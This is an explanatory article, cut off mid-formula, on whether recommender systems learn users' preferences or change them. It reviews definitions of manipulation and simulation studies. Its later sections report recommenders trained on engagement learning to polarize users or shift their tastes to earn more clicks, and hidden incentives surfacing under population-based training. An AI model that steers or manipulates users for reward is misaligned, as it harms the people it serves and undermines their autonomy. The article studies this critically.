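# Measuring whether recommender systems learn user preferences or change them

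## How does a recommender system decide what to show, and what does a click tell it?

A recommender system is software that selects items for a user, such as videos, products, songs, news articles or posts, from a collection too large for anyone to browse. Shops such as Amazon and video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok depend on these systems. Most recommender systems record what people click, watch or buy, and use that record to predict what each user will respond to next.

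The companies that run recommenders usually judge them by the same behavior, so a change to the system counts as an improvement if users click more after it. But the lists people see can also affect what they choose, both immediately and over time. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a recommender that gets more clicks has learned more about its users' preferences or has changed them, and how to measure the difference. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tested a range of recommendation algorithms on simulated users and found that an algorithm with a high click rate had not necessarily learned more about what users wanted at the start.

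### From millions of items to one list

When someone opens an app, the system has a fraction of a second to pick perhaps ten items out of millions or billions. According to Zou and Sun's *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025), industrial systems work in stages because scoring every item carefully would take too long. The stages are typically retrieval, ranking and re-ranking.

Retrieval cuts the whole collection down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A common method represents the user and every item as vectors (lists of numbers), which a model has learned to place so that users lie close to items they are likely to want. The candidate set for user *u* is then

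C(u) = { i ∈ I : sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ },

where I is the full collection, f_u and f_i are the vectors of the user and the item, sim measures how close they are, and τ is a cut-off. As *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this stage favors recall over precision. It should catch nearly all the relevant items, even at the price of letting in many irrelevant ones, because the ranking stage can still throw out a bad candidate but cannot bring back a good one that retrieval missed.

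In the ranking stage, a slower, more detailed model scores the remaining candidates, often by estimating the probability that the user will click. Developers train this model on logged clicks. Re-ranking then reorders the top of the list. Some re-ranking steps deal with how items affect one another, and others serve business aims. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization among those aims.

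The social network X has published much of its code, which gives an unusual look at a working recommender system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced what the 2025 version does when a user opens the For You feed. The system gathers about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't, then drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or already seen. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, adjusted by a few multipliers. For example, with the default settings in the code, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. Finally, the system mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and account suggestions.

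In X's published code, a post's score starts from predictions of what the user will do with it, which may not be what the user came for. The ranking weights in that code all default to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so outsiders cannot tell which kinds of engagement raise the score.

Some companies are trying to merge the stages into a single model. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one such system, which directly generates the videos to show on the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. But the stages have been hard to eliminate. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), by Chen, Yang and colleagues, reports that generative models of this kind usually serve as the retrieval stage and pass on between a hundred and more than a thousand candidates. In a live test, OneRec's own top choices matched the older staged system, with 0.01% more time spent in the app. Time in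 the app rose by 0.54% when a second model selected from OneRec's candidates.

### Scoring items alone or together

A point-wise ranker scores each item separately from the others in the list. For example, X (2026) explains in the documentation for its newer code that the ranking model blocks candidate posts from influencing one another, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch. This makes scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. After the model scores the posts, a separate step lowers the scores of posts when the same author appears repeatedly.

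People judge each item in a list partly by comparing it with the others. A $60 pair of headphones seems cheap beside a $150 pair and expensive beside a $25 one. A re-ranker takes the whole list as its input and reorders it to account for such effects. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Re-ranking for Recommendation*, built one around a transformer, a type of neural network that relates every item in the list directly to every other. They tested it on a live e-commerce system, with hundreds of thousands of users for each method, against a point-wise ranker (one that scores each item separately) without re-ranking. The re-ranker raised click-through rate (CTR), the share of displayed items that users click, by 2.6% in relative terms. Part of that gain came from adding a profile of each user's longer-term tastes to the model. Without the profile, the gain was 1.16%.

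### One list or many rounds

Someone who searches a shop for "desk lamp" gets back a page of lamps. Choosing and ordering the list of items a user sees at one time (the slate), without regard to what comes later, is called slate recommendation. Sequential recommendation takes place over many rounds and uses what the user did in earlier ones, as when a music app queues song after song and stops playing ballads once the listener has skipped two. Eide, Leslie and Frigessi (2021) built a sequential system for the Norwegian marketplace FINN.no. In *Dynamic Slate Recommendation with Gated Recurrent Units and Thompson Sampling*, they explain that recent behavior is worth tracking because a person who has just bought a computer will typically stop being interested in computers.

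Developers train a myopic recommender to maximize only the immediate response, such as the next click, even if it uses a long history of the user's behavior. They train a long-horizon recommender to maximize total engagement over many rounds, so it may pass over the item most likely to get a click now if another item is likely to bring the user back tomorrow.

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to build recommenders that optimize for long-term results. In this method, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a version for recommendation in which the program uses the user's features and history to choose a slate of items to show, and the reward is the engagement that follows, such as a watched video. A discount factor sets how much later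 rewards count relative to immediate ones.

The difficulty is the number of possible actions. Ten items drawn in order from 1,000 candidates can form roughly 10^30 different lists, and the program would need to estimate the long-run value of each. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) introduced SlateQ, a method that avoids this. Given certain assumptions, chiefly that the user picks one item from the list, the value of a list is the sum of its items' long-run values, each weighted by the chance that the user picks that item. In a live experiment on YouTube, adding these long-run estimates to an existing myopic recommender significantly increased user engagement.

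### What developers measure

Developers usually test a new model first on stored data. They set aside part of the log of past clicks, have the model score the items, and check whether the clicked ones rank near the top. Two common measures of this are AUC and NDCG. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. NDCG ("normalized discounted cumulative gain") gives a clicked item more credit the closer it is to the top of the list, then divides the total by the credit for the best possible order. If the list contains only one clicked item, NDCG is 1 when that item is first and 0.5 when it is third.

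These are offline metrics because they can be computed without showing anything to a user. Online metrics require real users and a running system. CTR is the standard example, and 40 clicks on 1,000 displayed items make a CTR of 4%. Companies generally compare two systems in an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. Zou and Sun consider A/B testing so essential to industrial work that they surveyed only papers whose methods had been A/B tested.

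An offline score measures agreement with the log, which contains users' responses to lists that an earlier system chose. The log does not record how a user would have responded to an item that never appeared, which Eide and colleagues call counterfactual. Many public datasets also omit which items appeared, so developers often train models as if users had considered every item on the platform. Eide and colleagues show that such models learn the platform's past display choices along with users' preferences.

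Training on a log with gaps can damage a recommender. Chen and colleagues took recommenders trained on Amazon review data, in which each test case has only one recorded "next item", and trained them further with reinforcement learning. On the office-products data, NDCG over the first ten places rose from 11.59% to 12.55%. But the share of cases in which the next item appeared anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%, a drop that a developer checking only the first ten places would have missed. They argue that this happened because the training treated every item other than the recorded one as a mistake, when many of those items were plausible choices.

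Click logs have a more serious limitation than missing entries when the question is how a recommender influences its users. How much a user likes an item depends partly on the items around it in the list, and *Context-aware Reranking with Utility Maximization for Recommendation* (2021) points out that re-ranking changes those surrounding items. A click logged under the old order is therefore weak evidence of how the user would respond to the new one. The problem grows over many rounds, because a different first list might have led to different clicks, then to a different second list, and perhaps eventually to different tastes. Since the log records only what happened under the old system, no score computed from it can show how the new system would affect its users.

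An A/B test fixes much of this, because real users respond to the new system's own lists. With random assignment, a company can be fairly confident that the new system caused the extra clicks, but it still does not know how the system caused them.

### Two explanations for the same gain

Zou and Sun observe that companies widely use click-through rate (CTR) to measure how accurate a recommender is. Under this interpretation, a rise in CTR means the system has learned its users' preferences better. Zhu and colleagues offer another explanation. People choose with limited time, memory and attention, which economists call bounded rationality, and they are susceptible to influences such as the decoy effect, in which an item looks better next to a worse alternative. A system trained to get clicks may pick up on such effects and lead people to choose things they did not favor beforehand. Zhu and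 colleagues call this manipulation, though other researchers define the term differently.

We can't tell from clicks alone whether a recommender has learned a user's preferences or changed them. In an invented example, two video services each replace their old recommender. Each service shows one typical user 200 videos before the change and 200 after. All the videos are about poker or cooking.

| | Service A | Service B |
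|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click at the start, each video shown alone | poker 50%, cooking 10% | poker 10%, cooking 30% |
| Old system: videos shown | 50 poker, 150 cooking | 100 poker, 100 cooking |
| Old system: clicks | 25 + 15 = 40 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| New system: videos shown | 100 poker, 100 cooking | 100 poker, 100 cooking |
| New system: clicks | 50 + 10 = 60 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| Change in CTR | 20% to 30% | 20% to 30% |

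The user of service A liked poker all along, but the old system showed her too little of it. The new system shows her more, and she still clicks on each kind of video at the same rate as before. The user of service B preferred cooking. His new system keeps the old mix of videos but places each poker video next to the dullest cooking video available, and he shifts most of his clicks to poker. Both services report the same gain, and under their new systems they record the same number of clicks on each subject. But 50 of the 60 clicks at service A went to the subject the user favored at the start, compared with 10 of the 60 at service B.

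An analyst at service B could see in the old record that cooking videos used to get more clicks. That would be only a weak clue, because people can tire of cooking videos on their own, and the old clicks were also responses to lists that a recommender had put together.

The re-ranker that Pei and colleagues tested produced real gains, but the reason for them is also unclear. It may have helped shoppers by putting the right products side by side, or it may have found arrangements that made mediocre products look attractive. Their live test counted views, clicks and revenue, all of which could go up in either case.

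To tell service A from service B, we need to know each user's initial preferences, meaning how likely the user was to click each item, shown alone, before any contact with the new system. An ordinary click log does not contain this information, and asking real people to go through a whole catalog one item at a time is hardly feasible. Zhu and colleagues instead get it from simulated users, which are programs that return a click probability for any given item or list.

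## When does influence on a preference count as manipulation?

Even a complete record of what a user wanted at the start would not settle whether a recommender manipulated her, because people come to choose new things for many reasons. Suppose that Ines joins a video service, and two months later most of her clicks go to poker videos. This could have happened in at least four ways:

- Ines already liked poker, and the system learned that from her clicks.
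- She prefers cooking videos, but the service puts each poker video next to a dull cooking video, and poker looks better by comparison.
- She had never watched poker. The service showed her a tournament, and she discovered that she enjoys it.
- She had watched poker before and found it boring. The service kept showing it to her until she came to like it.

The invented figures below give the chance that Ines clicks a poker video in each case.

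| What happened | Shown alone, before she joined | In the service's lists | Shown alone, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learned an existing taste | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The arrangement of the list swayed her | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| She discovered a taste | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Repeated exposure changed her taste | 10% | 40% | 40% |

If Ines is swayed only by how the videos are arranged, the effect disappears when she sees a poker video by itself. But discovering that she likes poker and coming to like it through repeated exposure would produce the same difference between her clicks before and after. Many people would welcome the discovery but feel uneasy about the slow change.

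### The definition used by Zhu and colleagues

One of Zhu and colleagues' two starting assumptions is that a user's behavior reflects her preferences at that moment. They need this assumption because click data record what people did but not why. Preferences in this sense can change within seconds, since they depend on the other items in the list and on what the user saw earlier. When Ines clicks a poker video next to a dull cooking video, she counts as preferring poker at that moment, even if she would choose cooking in any other setting.

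Their other assumption is that a recommender has manipulated a user if her preferences during the interaction differ from those she had before it and the change brings the platform more revenue, for example through clicks or purchases. They consider only two sources of influence, the order of items within a list and the order in which items appear over time, and do not claim to cover every kind of manipulation.

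This definition does not depend on intent. Zhu and colleagues argue that outsiders can rarely tell whether a black-box system influences people by design or as a by-product of training, and that the harm to users is the same either way.

This definition makes manipulation measurable because it does not require a researcher to find out what the developers wanted, whether Ines noticed anything, or whether she is worse off. The researcher needs only two sets of click probabilities and a count of the platform's gains. A simulated user can supply all of these, so researchers can run any two algorithms on the same users and compare the results.

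The definition misclassifies some cases. Under it, the service has manipulated Ines if she discovers that she loves poker and clicks more as a result. The definition also does not require the system to have caused the change. If Ines took up poker because her friends play it, she would still count as manipulated, because her preferences changed during the interaction and earned the platform clicks.

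The definition also doesn't cover other troubling cases. A misleading title attracts clicks even when the video appears alone, so clickbait can count among a user's initial favorites. A system can also keep a preference from changing. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommendations have made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences, a difficulty it calls Barrier-to-Exit. If Ines is tired of poker and would like to get into opera, but the service keeps offering her poker, her choices may stay the same, and a definition based on change would miss this influence.

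Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that Zhu and colleagues conflate manipulation with influence by treating any significant change in preference as manipulation. This is slightly unfair to the revised version of Zhu and colleagues' paper, which counts a change as manipulation only if the platform also gains. But this condition does little to answer the objection, because a platform also gains when it introduces people to things they are glad to have found.

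### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation without proposing their own. They found that these definitions draw on four features (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and asked how to measure each.

A system has an incentive to influence users if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues check for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. A recommender that maximizes clicks over many rounds has such a path, because it can get more clicks later by changing the user now. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this user tampering. But an incentive alone does not amount to manipulation. The system may lack the data or capacity to act on the incentive, and a system with no such incentive could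 influence someone by accident.

Intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behavior. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system, without supposing it has a mind, if its behavior makes sense as the result of planning how that behavior will affect some objective. If the service shows Ines poker videos at random to gather data and she gets hooked, that looks like an accident. But suppose she stops falling for the dull cooking videos and the system switches to another arrangement that works on her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this kind of adaptation, which preserves the system's influence when circumstances change, would be a sign of planning. There is no agreed test for intent, and several proposed tests require knowing what the system predicts about the world, which developers often cannot extract.

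Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If she knows about the influence and agrees to it, they would call it persuasion, and if she knows but does not agree, coercion. It is harder to say what she has to be unaware of, since she might know that a recommender chooses her videos but not what the company trained it to do. Asking her is also unreliable, because she may misunderstand the system, and a question such as "Did the app change your taste?" encourages her to say yes.

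To judge harm, we need to know how the user would have fared otherwise. Her initial state is a convenient comparison, but Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without being manipulated and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. We can instead compare her with an estimate of her natural preference shift, the change expected without the recommender's steering. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests treating natural shifts as safe. Someone still has to decide whether those shifts are good, because users might have become more polarized without the system.

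Carroll and colleagues consider it too broad to call all intentional influence manipulative, even though that definition would avoid the need to judge harm. A program that chooses the order of math exercises to help students learn is useful only because it changes what they believe, and a person could reasonably ask a recommender to do the same for her.

Requiring all four features would exclude Ines's happy discovery, which Zhu and colleagues' definition cannot exclude, but it would also make manipulation much harder to measure. Researchers can often work out a system's incentives from its training. To identify intent, they have to look inside the system. Covertness depends on what users understand, and harm requires a value judgment.

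### Manipulation as hidden influence

Philosophers have mostly emphasized covertness. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to understand her own choice. By contrast, a person usually knows when someone is persuading her with reasons or coercing her by removing options.

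Their cafeteria example resembles the case of Ines and the dull cooking videos. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level and the rest above or below is plausibly manipulative, because it uses a bias that diners do not notice. A nutrition label is not manipulative, since it gives diners information to think about. On this account, whether influence is manipulative depends on how it works, so a service could manipulate Ines without changing her preferences. For example, it could detect when she is lonely and offer her the poker videos she has always liked.

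Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it leaves them better off, because it interferes with their autonomy, meaning their ability to decide for reasons they recognize as their own. They accept that a large enough benefit could justify it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so whether a technology reduces autonomy is an empirical question.

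The definition also requires intention, which is awkward if the company only trained the system to get clicks and the system learned to recommend the dull cooking videos on its own. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* replaces this requirement with the condition that the influence be non-accidental. A recommender whose training reliably produces the effect would meet that condition, even if nobody planned it.

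The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. His paper *(Online) Manipulation* uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father does not want his daughter to travel to New York. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She can see what he is doing, but it still seems manipulative. Influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative, as when a nurse assists in an operation on an unconscious patient.

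Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. He later renamed this the indifference view because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. They are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. On this view, a recommender that picks videos only for the clicks they will bring might count as manipulative even when it shows a user what she already wanted. The label would then apply so widely that it could no longer distinguish a system that serves an existing taste from one that uses the layout to sway people.

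*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but fallible proxy for manipulation, since more covert influence is on average more manipulative. The hidden-influence view remains in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies manipulation in conversations with language models, defines it as covertly steering a user toward an objective that is hidden from her.

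Researchers can build covertness into a simulation. In *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, Mondragón Briseño (2024) modeled readers who use a book recommender whose owner wants to promote certain books. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, he assumed that the owner has a definite intention and passes it on to the system. He then varied whether readers knew about this intention.

| Condition | Change in readers' preferences |
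|---|---|
| The system promotes no particular books | 2.58% |
| It promotes books covertly | 9.79% |
| It promotes books and readers know | 4.01% |
| Readers know and also influence one another | 3.64% |

Covert promotion moved preferences 7.21 percentage points more than an ordinary recommender did, but most of that difference disappeared when the simulated readers knew the owner's intention. This result depends on how the simulation models readers' responses to that knowledge, so it is weak evidence that disclosure would protect real people. Measuring all preference change is too crude a way to identify manipulation, because it would include the 2.58% change that occurred when the system promoted nothing.

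### Was there a preference to begin with?

All of these definitions become harder to apply if Ines had no settled opinion of poker before the service asked her to choose. Psychologists have long argued that people often construct preferences as they choose. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites Dan Ariely and Michael Norton to support the claim that behavior often comes first and creates a new preference. Someone who clicks a poker video on a whim may conclude that she is the kind of person who likes poker, and click the next one for that reason. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) describes recommender use in similar terms, citing Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on the construction of preference.

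This makes the idea of an initial preference harder to defend. Zhu and colleagues show each item alone to remove the influence of its neighbors. But Franklin and colleagues report that people judge the same object differently when they assess it alone than when they compare it with alternatives. On the constructive view, seeing an item alone is one more setting in which a person forms a preference. It is not obvious why that preference should count as the real one, especially since a shopper may well make better decisions when she can compare.

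Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that observers cannot work out both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behavior alone. They must also make assumptions about what she ought to want. If Ines clicks on a poker video shown beside a dull cooking video, she might love cooking and have chosen poorly, or she might prefer poker in that setting and have chosen correctly. Her click fits both explanations equally well. Zhu and colleagues assume the second when they equate behavior with momentary preference. They then use the response to an isolated item as the standard for judging whether that preference has changed.

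I would not conclude that the initial preference is useless.

The baseline is a repeatable measurement of how a user responds under fixed conditions. If her responses differ from it, then something about the lists or the history affected them, but this does not show that the system pulled her away from what she truly wanted.

Economists offer another explanation for shifting choices, in which people have fixed tastes but do not know them. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who learns what she likes from experience while a company decides what she experiences. Each thing she consumes is a bundle of goods or features, and the enjoyment she gets at time *t* is

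u_t = α + x_t · β + ε_t,

where α is a known baseline, x_t lists how much of each feature the bundle contains, β lists how much she truly values each feature, and ε_t is random noise. She does not know β, so she estimates it from everything she has consumed so far, using ordinary least squares, a standard method for fitting a line to data. She revises her estimate, β̂, when an experience turns out better or worse than she expected. Leaving noise aside, the size of that surprise is x_t · (β − β̂).

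In an invented example, poker is worth 1 to Ines and a witty host is worth 5, but she believes poker is worth 4 and the host 2. The service shows her only poker videos with that host. With the baseline set to zero, she expects enjoyment of 4 + 2 = 6 and gets 1 + 5 = 6. Because her enjoyment matches what she expected, she keeps overrating poker however many of these videos she watches. A single poker video without the host would teach her more, because she would expect 4 and get 1.

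Della Lena and colleagues prove general versions of both points. The consumer learns the most about her tastes when she is offered one good at a time. A company that knows her true and estimated tastes can choose bundles in which her errors cancel out, so that she stops learning but keeps buying. It can also make some errors worse. If a bundle contains something she underrates, she may like the bundle more than she expected and also raise her opinion of something else in it that she already overrates.

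A company that knows neither a consumer's tastes nor her beliefs can still affect how fast she learns what she likes. She learns slowest from bundles that repeat the most popular combinations from her past, and faster from bundles that break up those combinations. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that recommenders could add some bundles that break up old combinations to help people find out what they like.

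The model is theoretical, and real people may not learn this way. It also assumes that Ines's true taste for poker can never change, which rules out one of the four explanations. But it shows a weakness in any definition that starts from initial preferences. Before Ines has tried poker, what she would click reflects her estimate of how much she would like it, which may be wrong. A service that helps her correct that estimate will change her choices and so may count as manipulative, while one that keeps her mistaken may not change them at all.

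The model also weakens the case that people construct their preferences as they go, because its consumer has fixed tastes and still makes the shifting, inconsistent judgments that Slovic and others described.

### Preferences about preferences

Perhaps Ines should decide whether the change was welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that only a user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. People also have preferences about their future tastes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them because he feels he is missing out.

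On this view, the same two months of poker videos could be fine for one person and manipulative for another. If Ines wanted to get into poker because her new colleagues play, the service helped her do that. If she used to have a gambling problem and had been trying to lose interest in cards, the service worked against that effort. The proposal also covers the user who wants to move on to opera and cannot, since Ashton and Franklin consider it bad for a system to trap people in tastes they want to leave behind.

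People also care how their tastes change. Ines may be happy to develop a taste for poker by reading about strategy but object to acquiring the same taste from a feed that wears her down. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without that person's permission. Like Klenk, they think it can happen openly.

As a remedy, they suggest asking users first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they are going to see. That would require the system to predict how a recommendation will change a particular user, which is far harder than predicting a click. They also suggest that a recommender could tell users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals, she could reply that her interest was a passing whim, and the system could discount those clicks.

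Meta-preferences are hard to obtain. They leave little trace in a click log, where a click on a guilty pleasure looks like any other click. Franklin and colleagues note that people do not always report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can affect the answer. They also note that commercial systems have largely abandoned users' stated ratings because past behavior predicts behavior better. The simulated users in the benchmark have no opinions about their own tastes, so Zhu and colleagues could not have applied this test.

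Even honest answers would leave problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine Facebook asking people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and observe that platforms have a direct conflict of interest with users who would say "less". Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak wish to have different tastes should not automatically override a strong taste. The timing of the question also matters. Before the change, Ines may not know what she would be missing, and afterward she would be judging her love of poker as someone shaped partly by two months of poker videos. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could also change the meta-preferences themselves, so that the user would sincerely endorse the tastes it had given her, but they do not know how easy that would be.

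## Why would a system learn to shift preferences if nobody asked it to?

Training a recommender to maximize engagement can lead it to change users' tastes, even if its developers never intended that. Suppose Ines finds poker boring until the service has shown her enough of it. At first she clicks 30% of the cooking videos and 10% of the poker videos she sees. After seeing 20 poker videos, she clicks 60% of the poker videos that follow, and she still clicks 30% of the cooking videos. For her next 100 videos, the service could show her only cooking or only poker.

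| Plan | Clicks on the first 20 videos | Clicks on the next 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cooking | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Only poker | 2 | 48 | 50 |

A myopic recommender chooses cooking every time because Ines is more likely to click on it (30% versus 10%). A long-horizon recommender, trained to maximize total clicks, does better with poker. If it tries the poker plan often enough, reinforcement learning will come to favor that plan for its higher total reward, even without a theory of how tastes form. Each click adds the same amount to the total whether Ines already had the taste or the service created it.

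The incentive disappears if exposure cannot make Ines like poker, or if she would click poker no more often than cooking once she did. Training also has to give enough weight to later clicks, because the poker plan's total clicks overtake the cooking plan's only at the 34th video. With a discount factor of 0.9, a click on each video is worth 10% less than a click on the one before, so the poker plan is worth about 1.6 clicks and the cooking plan about 3.0. With a factor of 0.999, the poker plan is worth about 47 clicks and the cooking plan about 29.

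### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) analyzes this incentive with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. At each step, the diagram includes the recommendation, the system's record of recent clicks, the reward, and the user's actual interests, which the system cannot observe.

They explain why the hidden interests matter with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click an article about federal politics.

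In the diagram, a recommendation can earn reward through an immediate click, as the designers want, or by changing the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when a system can increase its expected reward by changing those interests.

One way to decide whether a system exploits user tampering is to imagine training it again in a world where recommendations have no effect on users' interests. If the two versions would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one exploits tampering. The test is precise, but researchers can construct such a world only in simulation.

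The reward function already counts clicks accurately, so correcting it would not stop the system from changing the person who clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore argue that most proposed remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own scoring, do not apply here. One remedy that might apply is to model the user's preferences beforehand and reward the system for the clicks that the model predicts. But if a user became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep serving her old tastes.

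Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small simulation of political media. In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one of five users, who range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. For each recommendation, it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing item and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Based on research into social media users, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that content from the opposing side polarizes people. Showing a left-wing user a right-wing item therefore raises her chance of clicking left-wing items later, to a maximum of 75%.

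They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that uses experience to estimate the total future reward of each action in each situation. The system's only inputs were how many items from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. Each click earned a reward of 1, and the discount factor was 0.999. They chose basic Q-learning over the neural-network version common in recommender research because the basic version provably converges on the best policy, or rule for choosing actions.

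For left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing their responses to left-wing and centrist items. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing items, which these users now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user could not be polarized in this simulation, so the system recommended what that user already liked. The same three phases appeared with more extreme users who were not included in training.

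Showing the strongly left-wing user right-wing items first can bring more clicks overall. Suppose each right-wing item multiplies her chance of clicking left-wing items by 1.082 (an invented figure). Eight such items would raise that chance from 40% to the 75% ceiling. Those eight would bring about 0.8 clicks, and the remaining 22 recommendations, all left-wing, would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Showing her left-wing items throughout would bring only 12.

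In the actual simulation, the advantage was less clear. A crude policy that recommended sources at random for the first third of the episode, then stuck with the one that had done best, earned similar total rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs settled on the polarizing policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company might lose little by avoiding deliberate polarization, though the random phase would polarize some users by accident.

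Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find and use a polarizing effect without prior information about it. Because they built the effect into their simulated users, the experiment does not measure how easily real people could be polarized.

### When myopic training fails to stay myopic

If long horizons create the incentive, a natural remedy is to train only for the immediate response. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how reliable this remedy is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, which for a recommender are its users and their behavior.

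A change in who uses a service can improve a system's results without changing anyone's tastes. Suppose half of a service's users click 60% of what they see and the other half click 20%, so the overall click-through rate (CTR) is 40%. If the second group leaves, CTR rises to 60%. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates.

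*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* calls an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it did not exist, and "revealed" if the learner would act on it after enough training. Myopic training is supposed to hide any incentive to change users for a later payoff. The paper tests this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

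| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent always earns half a point more now by defecting, but it then earns one point less in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating is like showing Ines a poker video she will probably skip in order to get more clicks later. A myopic agent should always defect, and Krueger and colleagues count an agent as failing the test if it mostly cooperates.

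Agents trained with an ordinary myopic method passed. But many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but selection favored agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

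Failures occurred even when selection used scores from a single round. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current score tends to be higher. The same correlation can mislead a myopic learner even without selection. Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs when Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial first memory and a favorable starting point, but it always learned to defect without them.

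They also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users became more likely to return if the articles suited them. The recommenders were trained only to predict clicks. Population-based training made them accurate sooner, but it also made them change users' interests faster and further. The mix of users typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, those trained with the population-based method caused more change only above about 60% accuracy. Some drift was inevitable because exposure always increased interest, so the informative result is the difference between the training methods.

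As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the later benefits of its actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to close to the level of ordinary myopic training, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent. In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift.

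The same reasoning may apply to how companies choose their recommenders. If a company tests several myopic models for a month and keeps the one with the highest engagement, it is selecting partly for the models' effects on users during that month. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, and a few rounds of A/B testing put much weaker pressure on a system than thousands of rounds of automated selection. Still, someone who looks only at how a model was trained could miss an incentive created by how the company chose it.

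### Feedback loops need no incentive

Even a perfectly myopic recommender can change its users, because what it shows them today may affect what they like tomorrow. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied this loop mathematically. They write a user's interest in item *a* at step *t* as μ_t(a), a number that is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. In their simulation, the chance that she clicks is

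P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ_t(a))).

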